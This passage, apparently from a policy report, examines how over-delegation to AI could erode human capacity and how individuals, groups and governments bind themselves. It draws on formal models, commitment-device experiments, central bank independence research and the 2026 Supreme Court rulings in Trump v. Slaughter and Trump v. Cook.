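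Huang and Vishnoi (2026) turned part of the sequence into equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their model follows one person who does some tasks alone and gives the rest to AI. Her skill improves with practice and fades when she delegates. She delegates more when the AI outperforms her and less when it does worse. She ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything.

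Which of these happens depends on where she starts. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is the following share of tasks:

tipping point = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δa)

Here a is the AI's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ measures how strongly skill fades without practice. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the tipping point is one third. She recovers her independence if she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks but loses it if she starts at 40%. Raising the AI's skill to 0.8 lowers her tipping point to below one ninth. Better AI therefore makes her independence easier to lose, and it also makes the early results look good for longer.

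The trap disappears if she delegates a fixed share of her tasks. At a constant 20%, her skill settles at about 0.67, lower than it would be without AI but stable. This gives some theoretical support to rules that reserve a fixed share of cases for people, such as requiring a radiologist to read one scan in five unaided. But Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations to show the possible patterns and did not fit them to data. Experiments have measured loss of skill in some settings, but the thresholds above are not estimates for any real profession.

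*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) similarly argues that short-sighted government policy is the main cause of disempowerment once AI can do most intellectual work. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention make sudden crises more visible than slow dangers. Officials move money and staff to the crises and, as human deliberation starts to look too slow, delegate more decisions to AI. The experts who could have challenged the systems leave, and the values built into the systems become hard to revise.

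In Sahoo's model, a government's capacity to challenge AI recommendations shrinks by up to 8% a year through delegation and by another 9% if officials don't use that capacity. A government that delegated everything would have about 6% of its original capacity left after 15 years. Sahoo's simulations reach the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. Giving people formal ways to contest decisions delays that point but doesn't prevent it.

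That conclusion depends largely on how Sahoo wrote the main equation. It has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall, and changing the rates affects only how fast. He took the rates from research on topics such as outsourcing and prison privatisation. His one historical test is the US federal budget, where he finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Nearly all of that period came before governments could have delegated budgeting to AI, so the test shows at most that crises can crowd out prevention. He also says prevention made up about 86% of all federal spending before the crisis, which can't be right for a government that spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. His claim that short-sightedness drives the process is a hypothesis, and the timeline deserves little weight.

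Delegation can also help people keep a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research on groups whose members must each contribute to avert a shared disaster. In one simulation, choosing an agent with preset behaviour was the most beneficial option in the long run. Such an agent resembles the independent central banker because its owner can't give in to temptation halfway through. The review also warns of problems with using AI as an autonomous delegate, including inequality that may hinder its adoption.

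### Two rivals and a fine

Competition can produce over-delegation even if nobody loses skills or misjudges the future. Suppose two private hospital groups use AI to decide which patients need urgent treatment. Each can have a doctor review every decision or let the system decide alone. The table gives their yearly profits, using invented numbers, with group A's first.

| | B keeps human review | B delegates |
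|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its doctors, A raises its profit from 3 to 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A raises its profit from 1 to 2 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 if they had kept their doctors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As in other rivalries, each would gain from a rule requiring both to keep their doctors.

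Suppose a regulator fines any group that delegates, and the gain from delegating is initially 1. If the fine is F and the regulator detects a breach with probability q, the expected fine is qF, which deters only if it is greater than the gain. With a fine of 8 and a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected fine is 2, twice the initial gain. But if AI improves and the gain grows by 30% a year, it reaches 1.69 after two years and about 2.2 after three. Deterrence therefore fails in the third year, even though the rule, the fine and the rate of inspection are unchanged. More inspections would help for a while, but in the eighth year the gain exceeds 8, and even certain detection would not deter.

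Legislators could avoid this by tying the fine to the profit from delegating, or by threatening to close a group that breaks the rule. But the rule would then cost the industry more each year, so the industry would lobby harder against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of real limits on AI. The more value is lost to a limit, the greater the incentive to get around it, so they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, which may still be useful on the way to something more robust.

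There may be no regulator to fine countries, but two rivals that expect to keep competing can punish each other. Suppose each threatens to delegate forever if the other does so once. In the original example, a rival that delegates first gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year, because its profit falls from 3 to 2. The threat works if each rival values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each must be able to see whether the other's reviews are real, and the threat doesn't work if a single year of delegation gives one side a permanent lead.

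Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development because armies want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. Without verification, each side would also carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. Leaders of competing AI companies have called for a joint slowdown, which would at least address the competition between them, but that would need verification too.

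### Letting competitors choose whether to commit

A fine on everyone can also be a mistake if the behaviour it punishes is worth the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this possibility in a model of two teams racing to build a dominant AI product. A team can take safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and work faster. The winner takes a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tended to copy whichever strategy had done better.

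In the model's main example, skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Two teams that both skip them finish sooner, so over time they earn 1.5 × (1 − r) times as much as two careful teams, where r is the risk of disaster. The teams are therefore jointly better off skipping precautions if r is below about 33%, and taking them if it is higher. But a careful team loses the whole prize to a faster rival that avoids disaster, so skipping precautions still spreads whenever the risk is below about 78%. Competition leads the teams to a worse result than they could have had only when the risk is between about 33% and 78%.

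Han and colleagues first tried sanctions that slowed down any team caught skipping precautions. When sanctions did great harm to the offender and little to the punisher, they also suppressed much of the risk-taking below 33%, where it was beneficial. When they harmed both equally, much unwanted risk-taking remained above 33%. A regulator could avoid both errors by setting sanctions according to the risk, but it rarely knows the risk of a new technology in time.

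The alternative was to let teams decide whether to bind themselves. Before the race, two teams could agree to take precautions. A team that signed and then cheated faced sanctions, but a team that refused to sign did not. At low risk, most teams refused and worked fast. At moderate risk, the most successful teams signed, kept their word and punished cheats. Teams that refused gained no advantage over them, because these signers took precautions only when the other team had signed too. At high risk, most teams were careful without any agreement. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats. But if punishment was inefficient, some teams signed and cheated.

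"Beneficial" here means beneficial to the teams, because a disaster in this model destroys only the winnings of the team that caused it. That is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If each disaster also did outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%. Patients and civilians are outsiders in this sense, so the case for letting a hospital group or an army opt out is much weaker than the case for letting a software firm risk its own money. The teams in the model also learn by copying the survivors of many earlier races, but a society that had irrevocably handed over authority could not try again.

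Real competitors may not behave like the simulated ones, which either always took precautions or never did unless they had an agreement. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental version of the race in which skipping precautions earns players more in every round but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Human players' strategies varied more than those of advanced language models, which tended towards extreme policies. The simple strategies in the simulation may therefore describe AI systems better than they describe people, which would matter if companies let AI choose their competitive strategy.

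### If organizations change slowly

All of these models leave out most of what an organization must do before it can delegate. It has to redesign procedures, retrain staff, settle who is liable and persuade regulators. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on such human and organizational change than on progress in AI itself. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

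Their main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Much of government is also open-ended, so a minister may have to wait longer for good evidence that AI can set a budget than for evidence that it can find errors in one.

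If they are right, the timelines in the other models are too short. In the hospital example, a gain that grew by 5% a year instead of 30% would not overtake the expected fine until the fifteenth year. A large one-off cost of reorganizing could keep both groups from delegating for some time. Legislators would have more time to notice a problem and raise the fine.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the argument about direction. If each step towards delegation helps the organization that takes it, and few organizations go back, a slower process can end in the same place. Some steps may also be quick. A benefits office that already has software recommending decisions can let it make them by changing a setting and reassigning the caseworkers. A government may also delegate open-ended tasks prematurely, while AI still performs them poorly, because poor results are harder to detect where nobody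 agrees on the right answer.

Kapoor and colleagues' essay announces a research organization that will study these bottlenecks, but for now its claim about pace also rests largely on argument. They do not want to preserve every bottleneck. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and ask whether drug testing could be faster. An obstacle that exists because of habit or old paperwork is not a commitment, since nobody chose it as a limit on AI and a reformer can remove it for good reasons. For example, a hospital that keeps its doctors only because its computer system is out of date may no longer need them once it replaces the system.

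## Experiments with people and groups that bind themselves

Only experiments can show whether people choose the commitments that a model implies they should want, and whether they choose well. Some of the best evidence on individuals comes from rural banks in the Philippines.

### Savers and smokers

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank on the island of Mindanao to offer a new account to 710 randomly chosen clients. It paid the same 4% interest as their existing account, but they could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen themselves, except in emergencies such as a death in the family. Clients had little reason to want the account unless they feared temptation or demanding relatives, and 202 of them (28%) opened one.

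Before the offer, interviewers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos immediately or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27% were more impatient in the first choice than in the second, as one would expect of people who give in to temptation. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. The difference among men was small and may have been due to chance.

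After a year, average savings in the group offered a locked account, including those who declined it, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. The difference was about 81% of what clients had held at the start, but the estimate is imprecise. A third group received the same visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of a locked account, and its average savings were not reliably lower than those of the first group. The clearest effect was that the offer made clients about 6 percentage points more likely to raise their savings by over a fifth, compared with those who received only encouragement.

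Half of the accounts never received a second deposit. Only six of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year, and the others could not withdraw their money until they did. The account restricted withdrawals but did not require deposits. Clients could have arranged automatic transfers from their ordinary accounts, but only two of the 202 did, partly because many rarely used those accounts.

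*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher device with the same bank. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed or didn't show up. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. On average they deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Two thirds of them failed and lost their deposits.

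A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted people who did not take the test. This is a large improvement, since only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit, and it suggests that a temporary commitment can have a lasting effect.

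It is less clear that the contract itself produced the improvement. In the largest wave of the experiment, 24% of tested signers passed the surprise test, compared with 18% of tested smokers who had declined the contract and 14% of the control group. Fewer than one in ten smokers offered the contract signed it, so those who declined account for most of the gap between the smokers offered it and the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more achievable. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

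### Choosing a device that is too weak

John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tried to fix the weakness of the locked account by making people commit to deposits. Working with another bank on Mindanao, she helped several hundred people plan their savings for a large expense, such as school fees. The bank then offered a random half of her sample an account that bound them to regular instalments. Anyone who fell three instalments behind paid a penalty to charity. Clients set their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, and 80% chose the minimum, which was about a day's wage.

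Of those offered the account, 27% accepted, and 55% of those who accepted defaulted. Yet the offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times as much as an offer of the older locked account, which John also tested. A bank or ministry that looked only at average savings would call the new account a success, even though most people who signed up lost money on it.

John's explanation starts from the smallest penalty that would make someone save. Leaving out the risk that she loses her income, it is:

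smallest effective penalty = cost now − β × benefit later

Here β is the weight she gives to later benefits when it is time to save. Suppose saving means giving up 600 pesos now for a benefit worth 1,000 later. If β is 0.4, the later benefit counts as only 400, so the penalty must be at least 200 to make her save. But if she expects β to be 0.5, she will think a penalty of 100 is enough. She signs for 100, fails to save and pays the penalty, so she would have been better off with no contract. If she expected β to be 0.6 or more, she would see no need for a contract and lose nothing by refusing one. The people most at risk are therefore those who know they have a problem but underestimate it.

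A woman who knew that her β was 0.4 might choose a penalty of 200, or refuse to sign if her income was so uncertain that she could easily lose the 200 through bad luck. John found some support for this. Among people whose survey answers showed a bias towards immediate rewards, those more aware of temptation were less likely to sign and less likely to default if they did. Her measure of awareness was rough, since it came from a question about how people would be tempted to use ten imaginary restaurant vouchers. The timing of the defaults is better evidence against bad luck as the main cause. Over half came right after clients opened their accounts, whereas illness and lost wages would have occurred throughout the savings period.

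John also reviewed other experiments with voluntary commitments. The table sets two of them beside the three Philippine studies.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Followed through, among those who accepted | Penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock savings until they reach a target amount | 28% (including accounts with a target date) | 10% within a year | Money stays locked |
| Stop smoking for a nicotine test | 11% | 34% | Deposit lost |
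| Save in regular instalments | 27% | 45% | Penalty the client chose |
| Never go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% | Stake lost, $58 on average |
| Meet a daily data-entry target | 36% | 97% | Half of the day's pay |

The data-entry workers are the exception. They chose cautious targets, but their employer set a large penalty. This is a useful model for a rule on AI. A legislature might do better to require radiologists to read a small share of scans unaided, with a penalty no hospital could ignore, than to require this for every scan with a token fine. But a cautious target may protect very little. Follow-through is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because a smoker who fails the test may still smoke less.

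People who sign up for a commitment also may not understand their own temptations. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Some were probably agreeing to whatever the researchers proposed. Public support for a limit on AI might be just as shallow, and a poll taken before anyone has had to give something up because of the limit would not reveal this.

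### Groups that can leave nothing for the next

A saver who breaks a commitment mainly hurts herself, but a society that delegates too much may hurt people who had no part in the decision. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied that kind of harm in an experiment in *Cooperating with the future*. Groups of five, called generations, took turns drawing from a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another one, so players never knew how many people would depend on them.

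When players decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, a fair share. But only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth. If four players take 10 units each and a fifth takes 20, the group takes 60 instead of 50, so one greedy player can ruin the pool for everyone who comes later.

Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. Two players who wanted 20 could no longer outweigh three who wanted 10. All 20 pools in this version survived until their games ended. The share of players who chose 10 or less rose to 88%, probably because restrained players no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of them.

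In a third version, the vote bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. This mostly failed. When Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games from players' actual decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations under the full vote and only 1.5% under the partial one. They compared the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound some countries and not others. An AI agreement that covered three of five leading developers would have a similar gap. In the game, taking one unit too many destroys the whole pool. The gap would matter less if each act of over-delegation did separate damage, because an agreement among three developers would still prevent some of it.

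Nobody knows where the tipping points in delegation to AI lie. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) repeated the experiment with an uncertain limit. Some players knew that the pool would fail if their group took more than 40 units, while others knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Without a vote, 17% of groups left enough in the pool when they knew the limit, and 23% did when they didn't know it. With a vote, the figures were 88% and 85%. Each version had only ten pools and players could earn a bonus of at most a dollar, so small differences mean little, but the effect of voting is far too large to dismiss.

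Balmford and colleagues also separated the effect of applying the median from the effect of voting on what players chose. They took the choices of players who had no vote and calculated what would have happened if the median had applied. With a known limit, the share of groups that left enough would have risen from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% when players voted. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing more restraint once they knew it would bind everyone. With an uncertain limit, the median rule accounted for more of the improvement.

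Neither experiment shows that one generation can bind another. Each group voted only for itself, and the first group could not stop the fifth from emptying the pool. The pools lasted because most players in nearly every new group were willing to leave something. If most had wanted to take 20, the vote would have forced the others to take 20 as well.

*Inherited Institutions* comes closer to the problem of later majorities. In this experiment, one generation of players either voted on whether to fine people who did not contribute to a shared fund, or had a random draw decide for them. A later generation then played under the result. A vote for the fines did not by itself make them more effective for the later players, although a vote against them may have done lasting harm. Lawmakers who pass a limit on AI by a large majority should not count on the memory of that vote to make people obey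 the limit twenty years later.

### Groups that choose their own enforcement

The researchers gave players in Hauser's experiment a voting rule, but societies have to create their own rules. Other experiments let groups decide whether to create them. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, in *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, found that groups cooperated much more under a system of rewards or punishments that they had chosen than under one that the researchers imposed. But groups usually voted for rewards, although punishment sustained cooperation better, much as the savers preferred the lowest penalty. Experience may partly correct this tendency. Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, in *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, let players vote on sanctions and move between two groups. Players increasingly voted for sanctions as the game went on, and their payoffs were higher than when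 only one group had sanctions and nobody could vote on them.

Earlier experiments had found that small groups could set up an institution to enforce cooperation among themselves. In *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that such institutions almost never formed when groups had eight or twelve people instead of four. An earlier draft attributed this partly to the voting rule and partly to holdouts, who became more reluctant to change their minds in larger groups. Individual players' preferences were similar across group sizes. The effect of group size is discouraging for a treaty among nearly 200 states, but less so for an agreement among the few companies that build the most advanced AI.

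### What carries over to a society

In all of these experiments, somebody outside the group enforced the rule. The bank kept the smokers' deposits, and the researchers' software gave every player the median. No state has such an enforcer. An industry can also lobby a legislature to weaken a rule, while the smokers could not lobby the bank to lower the pass mark in the fifth month. The success rates are therefore probably closer to an upper limit for states than to a forecast, at least for rules that powerful groups want to break.

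A law also binds people who would never have volunteered. Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effects of a compulsory pension scheme, because the account may work differently for people who would have refused it. The same caution applies to a law on AI, which would cover both enthusiastic and reluctant companies. Compulsion may still have an advantage, since it reaches people who wrongly believe they need no help.

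Most societies decide through representatives, whereas the players voted directly on the amount. Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which electing representatives to decide for a group led to less cooperation. A parliament may therefore do worse than the median vote, even if most voters favour restraint.

Real generations overlap, though, so people who delegate too much may live to regret it. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50% chance of passing the resource on to themselves. These players generally left more for the next generation, but the effect disappeared when the researchers played a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the noise made the group seem larger, so players saw less chance of benefiting from their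 own restraint. If they are right, a voter in a country of millions may feel that her stake in the future is very small, even if she expects to live another fifty years.

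## Central banks, independent agencies and budget rules

Governments often try to make up for the lack of an outside enforcer by creating one inside the state. They hand a tempting decision, such as setting interest rates, to officials they cannot easily dismiss, or they write a borrowing limit into law and ask a court or council to enforce it. Many countries have done both for decades, and these are now the best-documented cases of societies binding themselves.

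### Independence and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored 16 rich countries from 1 to 4 for central bank independence and compared the scores with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the top score and inflation of about 3% a year, while New Zealand and Spain had the lowest scores and inflation of about 8%. Countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly or have more unemployment, so their low inflation seemed to have almost no downside, as Barro and Gordon's model predicts.

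Sixteen countries are a small sample. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, found no link between legal independence and inflation in developing countries. How often the governor changed predicted inflation much better. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one year on average, an erosion of independence that an index based on statutes could not detect.

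Larger datasets have partly restored the case for legal independence. Garriga (2016) coded central bank statutes in 182 countries for *Central Bank Independence in the World*. Using that data, Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) found in *More Effective than We Thought* that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 earlier studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*. They found signs that journals preferred to publish positive results, but a link between independence and lower inflation remained after they corrected for this. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in Central Bank Independence*, tracked the laws of 155 countries over a century and found that governments kept strengthening independence after the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

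None of this shows that independence causes low inflation. Countries where people strongly oppose inflation may be more likely to choose an independent central bank, and would have had low inflation anyway. Posen (1995) argues in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that banks and other financial firms, which often lose from inflation, lobby for both an independent central bank and low inflation where they are politically strong. Once Posen accounted for the strength of this opposition, legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. If he is right, a country without such a lobby could copy the German statute exactly and gain almost nothing.

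Sudden reforms are a better test, since a country's attitude to inflation rarely changes in a week. In May 1997 a new British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of taking office. Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, used bond prices to infer what inflation investors expected many years ahead. These expectations moved in response to economic news before the reform, but mostly stopped doing so afterwards. Part of the change may have come from what investors learned about the new government when it gave up a power it could have kept. Even so, the British case suggests that a legal reform can make a promise more credible, at least where people expect the government to obey the law.

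### What happens when presidents push

Independence matters only if politicians would otherwise interfere and cause harm. Drechsel (2024) tried to measure the harm in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*. He used archives to count the personal contacts between US presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. But a president may contact the Fed for innocent reasons, such as a banking crisis, so the number of contacts doesn't measure pressure.

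To separate the two, Drechsel used the months before the 1972 election, when Nixon is known to have pressed the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, for lower rates. He set his statistical model to attribute that episode mainly to political pressure, then estimated what followed similar patterns at other times. Half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raised prices by about 7% or 8%. Drechsel found no clear gain in output or jobs.

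The estimate depends heavily on one president, and the size of the effect is uncertain because price controls, the end of the dollar's link to gold and an oil shock came in the same years. The direction of the effect matches what happened in Turkey, where the pressure was far more open.

Turkey strengthened its central bank's independence by law in 2001. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees gave the president direct control over appointing the governor. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes high interest rates cause inflation, then dismissed three governors in under two years. The first, Murat Çetinkaya, had kept the main interest rate at 24% and refused to cut it when asked. Erdoğan dismissed Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor cut it to 14% by the end of that year and kept cutting. Official inflation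 rose from 16% in the month of Ağbal's dismissal to over 85% in October 2022.

Energy prices were rising everywhere at the time, but inflation in the euro area peaked below 11%. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new team, which raised the interest rate from 8.5% to 50% in ten months. Turkey's commitment failed in law first, when decrees removed the legal obstacles to dismissing central bank officials, and then in practice. Investors punished each dismissal by selling the currency, but nobody in Turkey could stop the next one.

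### Two rulings on 29 June 2026

Congress has long tried to constrain American presidents by allowing them to dismiss certain officials only for a good reason. For the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, the permitted reasons were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. Courts at first applied that precedent broadly to boards with several members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

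The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began in March 2025, when President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of anything. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution allowed him to remove them. Slaughter sued, and a district court followed the 1935 precedent and ruled for her.

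The justices reversed that decision by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power only if the president can dismiss them. He called the FTC's work executive because the agency writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them under about 80 statutes.

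Slaughter had also argued that Congress relied on the precedent for decades when it designed agencies. Levinson expects arrangements to last partly because people invest in them in this way, but Roberts answered that the reliance was "precisely the problem". The Court had already narrowed the precedent's protection by declining to extend it in 2010 and again in 2020, while the FTC's statute stayed the same.

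Most other independent agencies probably lost their protection too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Justice Sonia Sotomayor's warning in dissent that the ruling would disrupt bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the ruling's language was broad enough to give the president direct control of nearly all federal employees. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) recounts that Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, was uneasy that the president now also controlled the legislative and judicial powers Congress had given these agencies.

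On the same morning, Roberts delivered the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which had the opposite outcome. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, a housing official appointed by Trump accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump called for her resignation on social media within half an hour and announced five days later that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor in the central bank's 111 years. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

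The government asked the justices to suspend that order. It argued that courts could not review a president's judgment of what counts as cause, that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was enough, and that courts could not keep a governor in office in the meantime. The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments by five votes to four. Any one of them would have let presidents dismiss governors more or less at will. But Roberts decided the application on the narrow ground that Trump had given Cook no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline, though not to a trial.

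Roberts went further than this ground required. He held that the protection is constitutional and that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. He said judges should ask whether the charge shows the governor is unfit for the post or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Without such limits, he wrote, a governor would know that any past misstep could become a pretext for removing her, and this would weigh on her when she voted.

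### Why only one of them held

The statutes' wording does not explain the difference. The FTC's law listed the permitted reasons for dismissal, while the Federal Reserve's has only the vague phrase "for cause", so a lawyer comparing the two might have expected FTC commissioners to be better protected from dismissal.

Roberts's own explanation began with the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless. To restore its credit, it had to "tie its own hands" and let a separate bank issue money. The First and Second Banks of the United States later had directors who mostly answered to private shareholders, and Roberts placed the Federal Reserve in their tradition. That history is less reassuring than he made it sound, because elected politicians ended both banks. Congress let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811. In 1832 Andrew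 Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank, which he could not control, and then easily won re-election.

Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* finds this history superficial and hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Slaughter*. If everyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president, it is not obvious why setting interest rates should exempt officials who also regulate banks. The analysis concludes that a majority of the justices made a policy judgment that political control of monetary policy would do unacceptable damage. Roberts came close to admitting this when he declined to "sow doubt" about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

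The votes support that reading. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The three liberal justices, who wanted to protect both agencies, joined Roberts and Kavanaugh in *Cook*. Of the four dissenters in *Cook*, only Clarence Thomas wrote that the Constitution lets presidents fire governors at will. According to Brookings, the other dissenters objected to how much the Court had decided so early in the case. The protection therefore rests on five votes, though not all four dissenters firmly oppose it.

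Trump's lawyers had also challenged the Federal Reserve's protection less forcefully than the FTC's. In *Slaughter* they claimed that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional, but in *Cook* they conceded, for the purposes of that case, that the Federal Reserve's was valid, and argued only about what it required. They may have doubted that they could win, and they probably also worried that investors would react badly to an open claim that the president can fire central bankers whenever he likes. If lenders expect more inflation, they demand higher interest on government debt the same day, and the administration has to pay it. When a president replaces an FTC commissioner, consumers may eventually pay more because two companies merged, but few will connect the higher prices to the change of commissioner.

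The Fed also seems to have had more protection than the FTC outside the courts. In late 2025 the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over his testimony about a building renovation. It dropped the investigation in April 2026, reportedly because at least one Republican senator would not help confirm Trump's nominee to succeed Powell until it did, according to Brookings. Trump needed that senator's vote, and the senator used it to protect the Fed. The FTC's commissioners seem to have had no Republican defender who was both able and willing to apply similar pressure.

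The ruling in *Slaughter* matters for AI because an agency that wrote rules for AI companies, inspected them and took them to court would look much like the FTC. Congress could still create such an agency, but probably could not protect its leaders from being fired by a president who wanted a system approved. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would not be a safe alternative, because Roberts warned in a footnote, quoted by Brookings, that the Fed's exception might not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Other countries' constitutions may allow stronger protection.

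### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump treated the decision in *Cook* as a list of steps to complete. On the day of the ruling he called it "strictly procedural" and promised immediate action. In a letter that The Jerusalem Post dates to 5 August, the White House told Cook that the president was considering removing her and gave her three weeks to respond. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook after Supreme Court* (2026), citing sources who knew the letter's contents, reported that the White House alleged gross negligence and maintained that her conduct cast doubt on her trustworthiness even if it was not a crime.

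Cook's lawyers replied on 26 August that any errors were "an entirely inadvertent oversight". According to Axios' *Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026), they pointed to documents in which she had called the Atlanta property a second home, and to press reports of similar discrepancies in the mortgages of Trump and members of his cabinet. No prosecutor has charged her.

In October the White House set up a committee of inquiry to recommend whether there was cause to fire Cook. It planned a hearing for 5 November, when she was due at meetings in Europe. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" and said she could not appear until after the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). Kevin Hassett, a member of the committee, said the hearing had moved to December (The Dispute Index, 2026, *White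 House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook*). By mid-November her lawyer was saying that she would not take part unless the White House changed the process, and that she had "no legal obligation" to take part (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

The commitment to the Federal Reserve's independence has therefore held so far against a president who tried to break it. Cook was still a governor more than a year after Trump announced that he had fired her. But a hearing run by the president's own staff may satisfy the procedural requirement, and judges would then have to decide whether the mortgage documents amount to cause. The majority's standard makes that case hard for the government to win, though no court has yet applied the standard to actual facts. The justices also did not settle whether a governor who has had her hearing can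 stay in office during a lawsuit.

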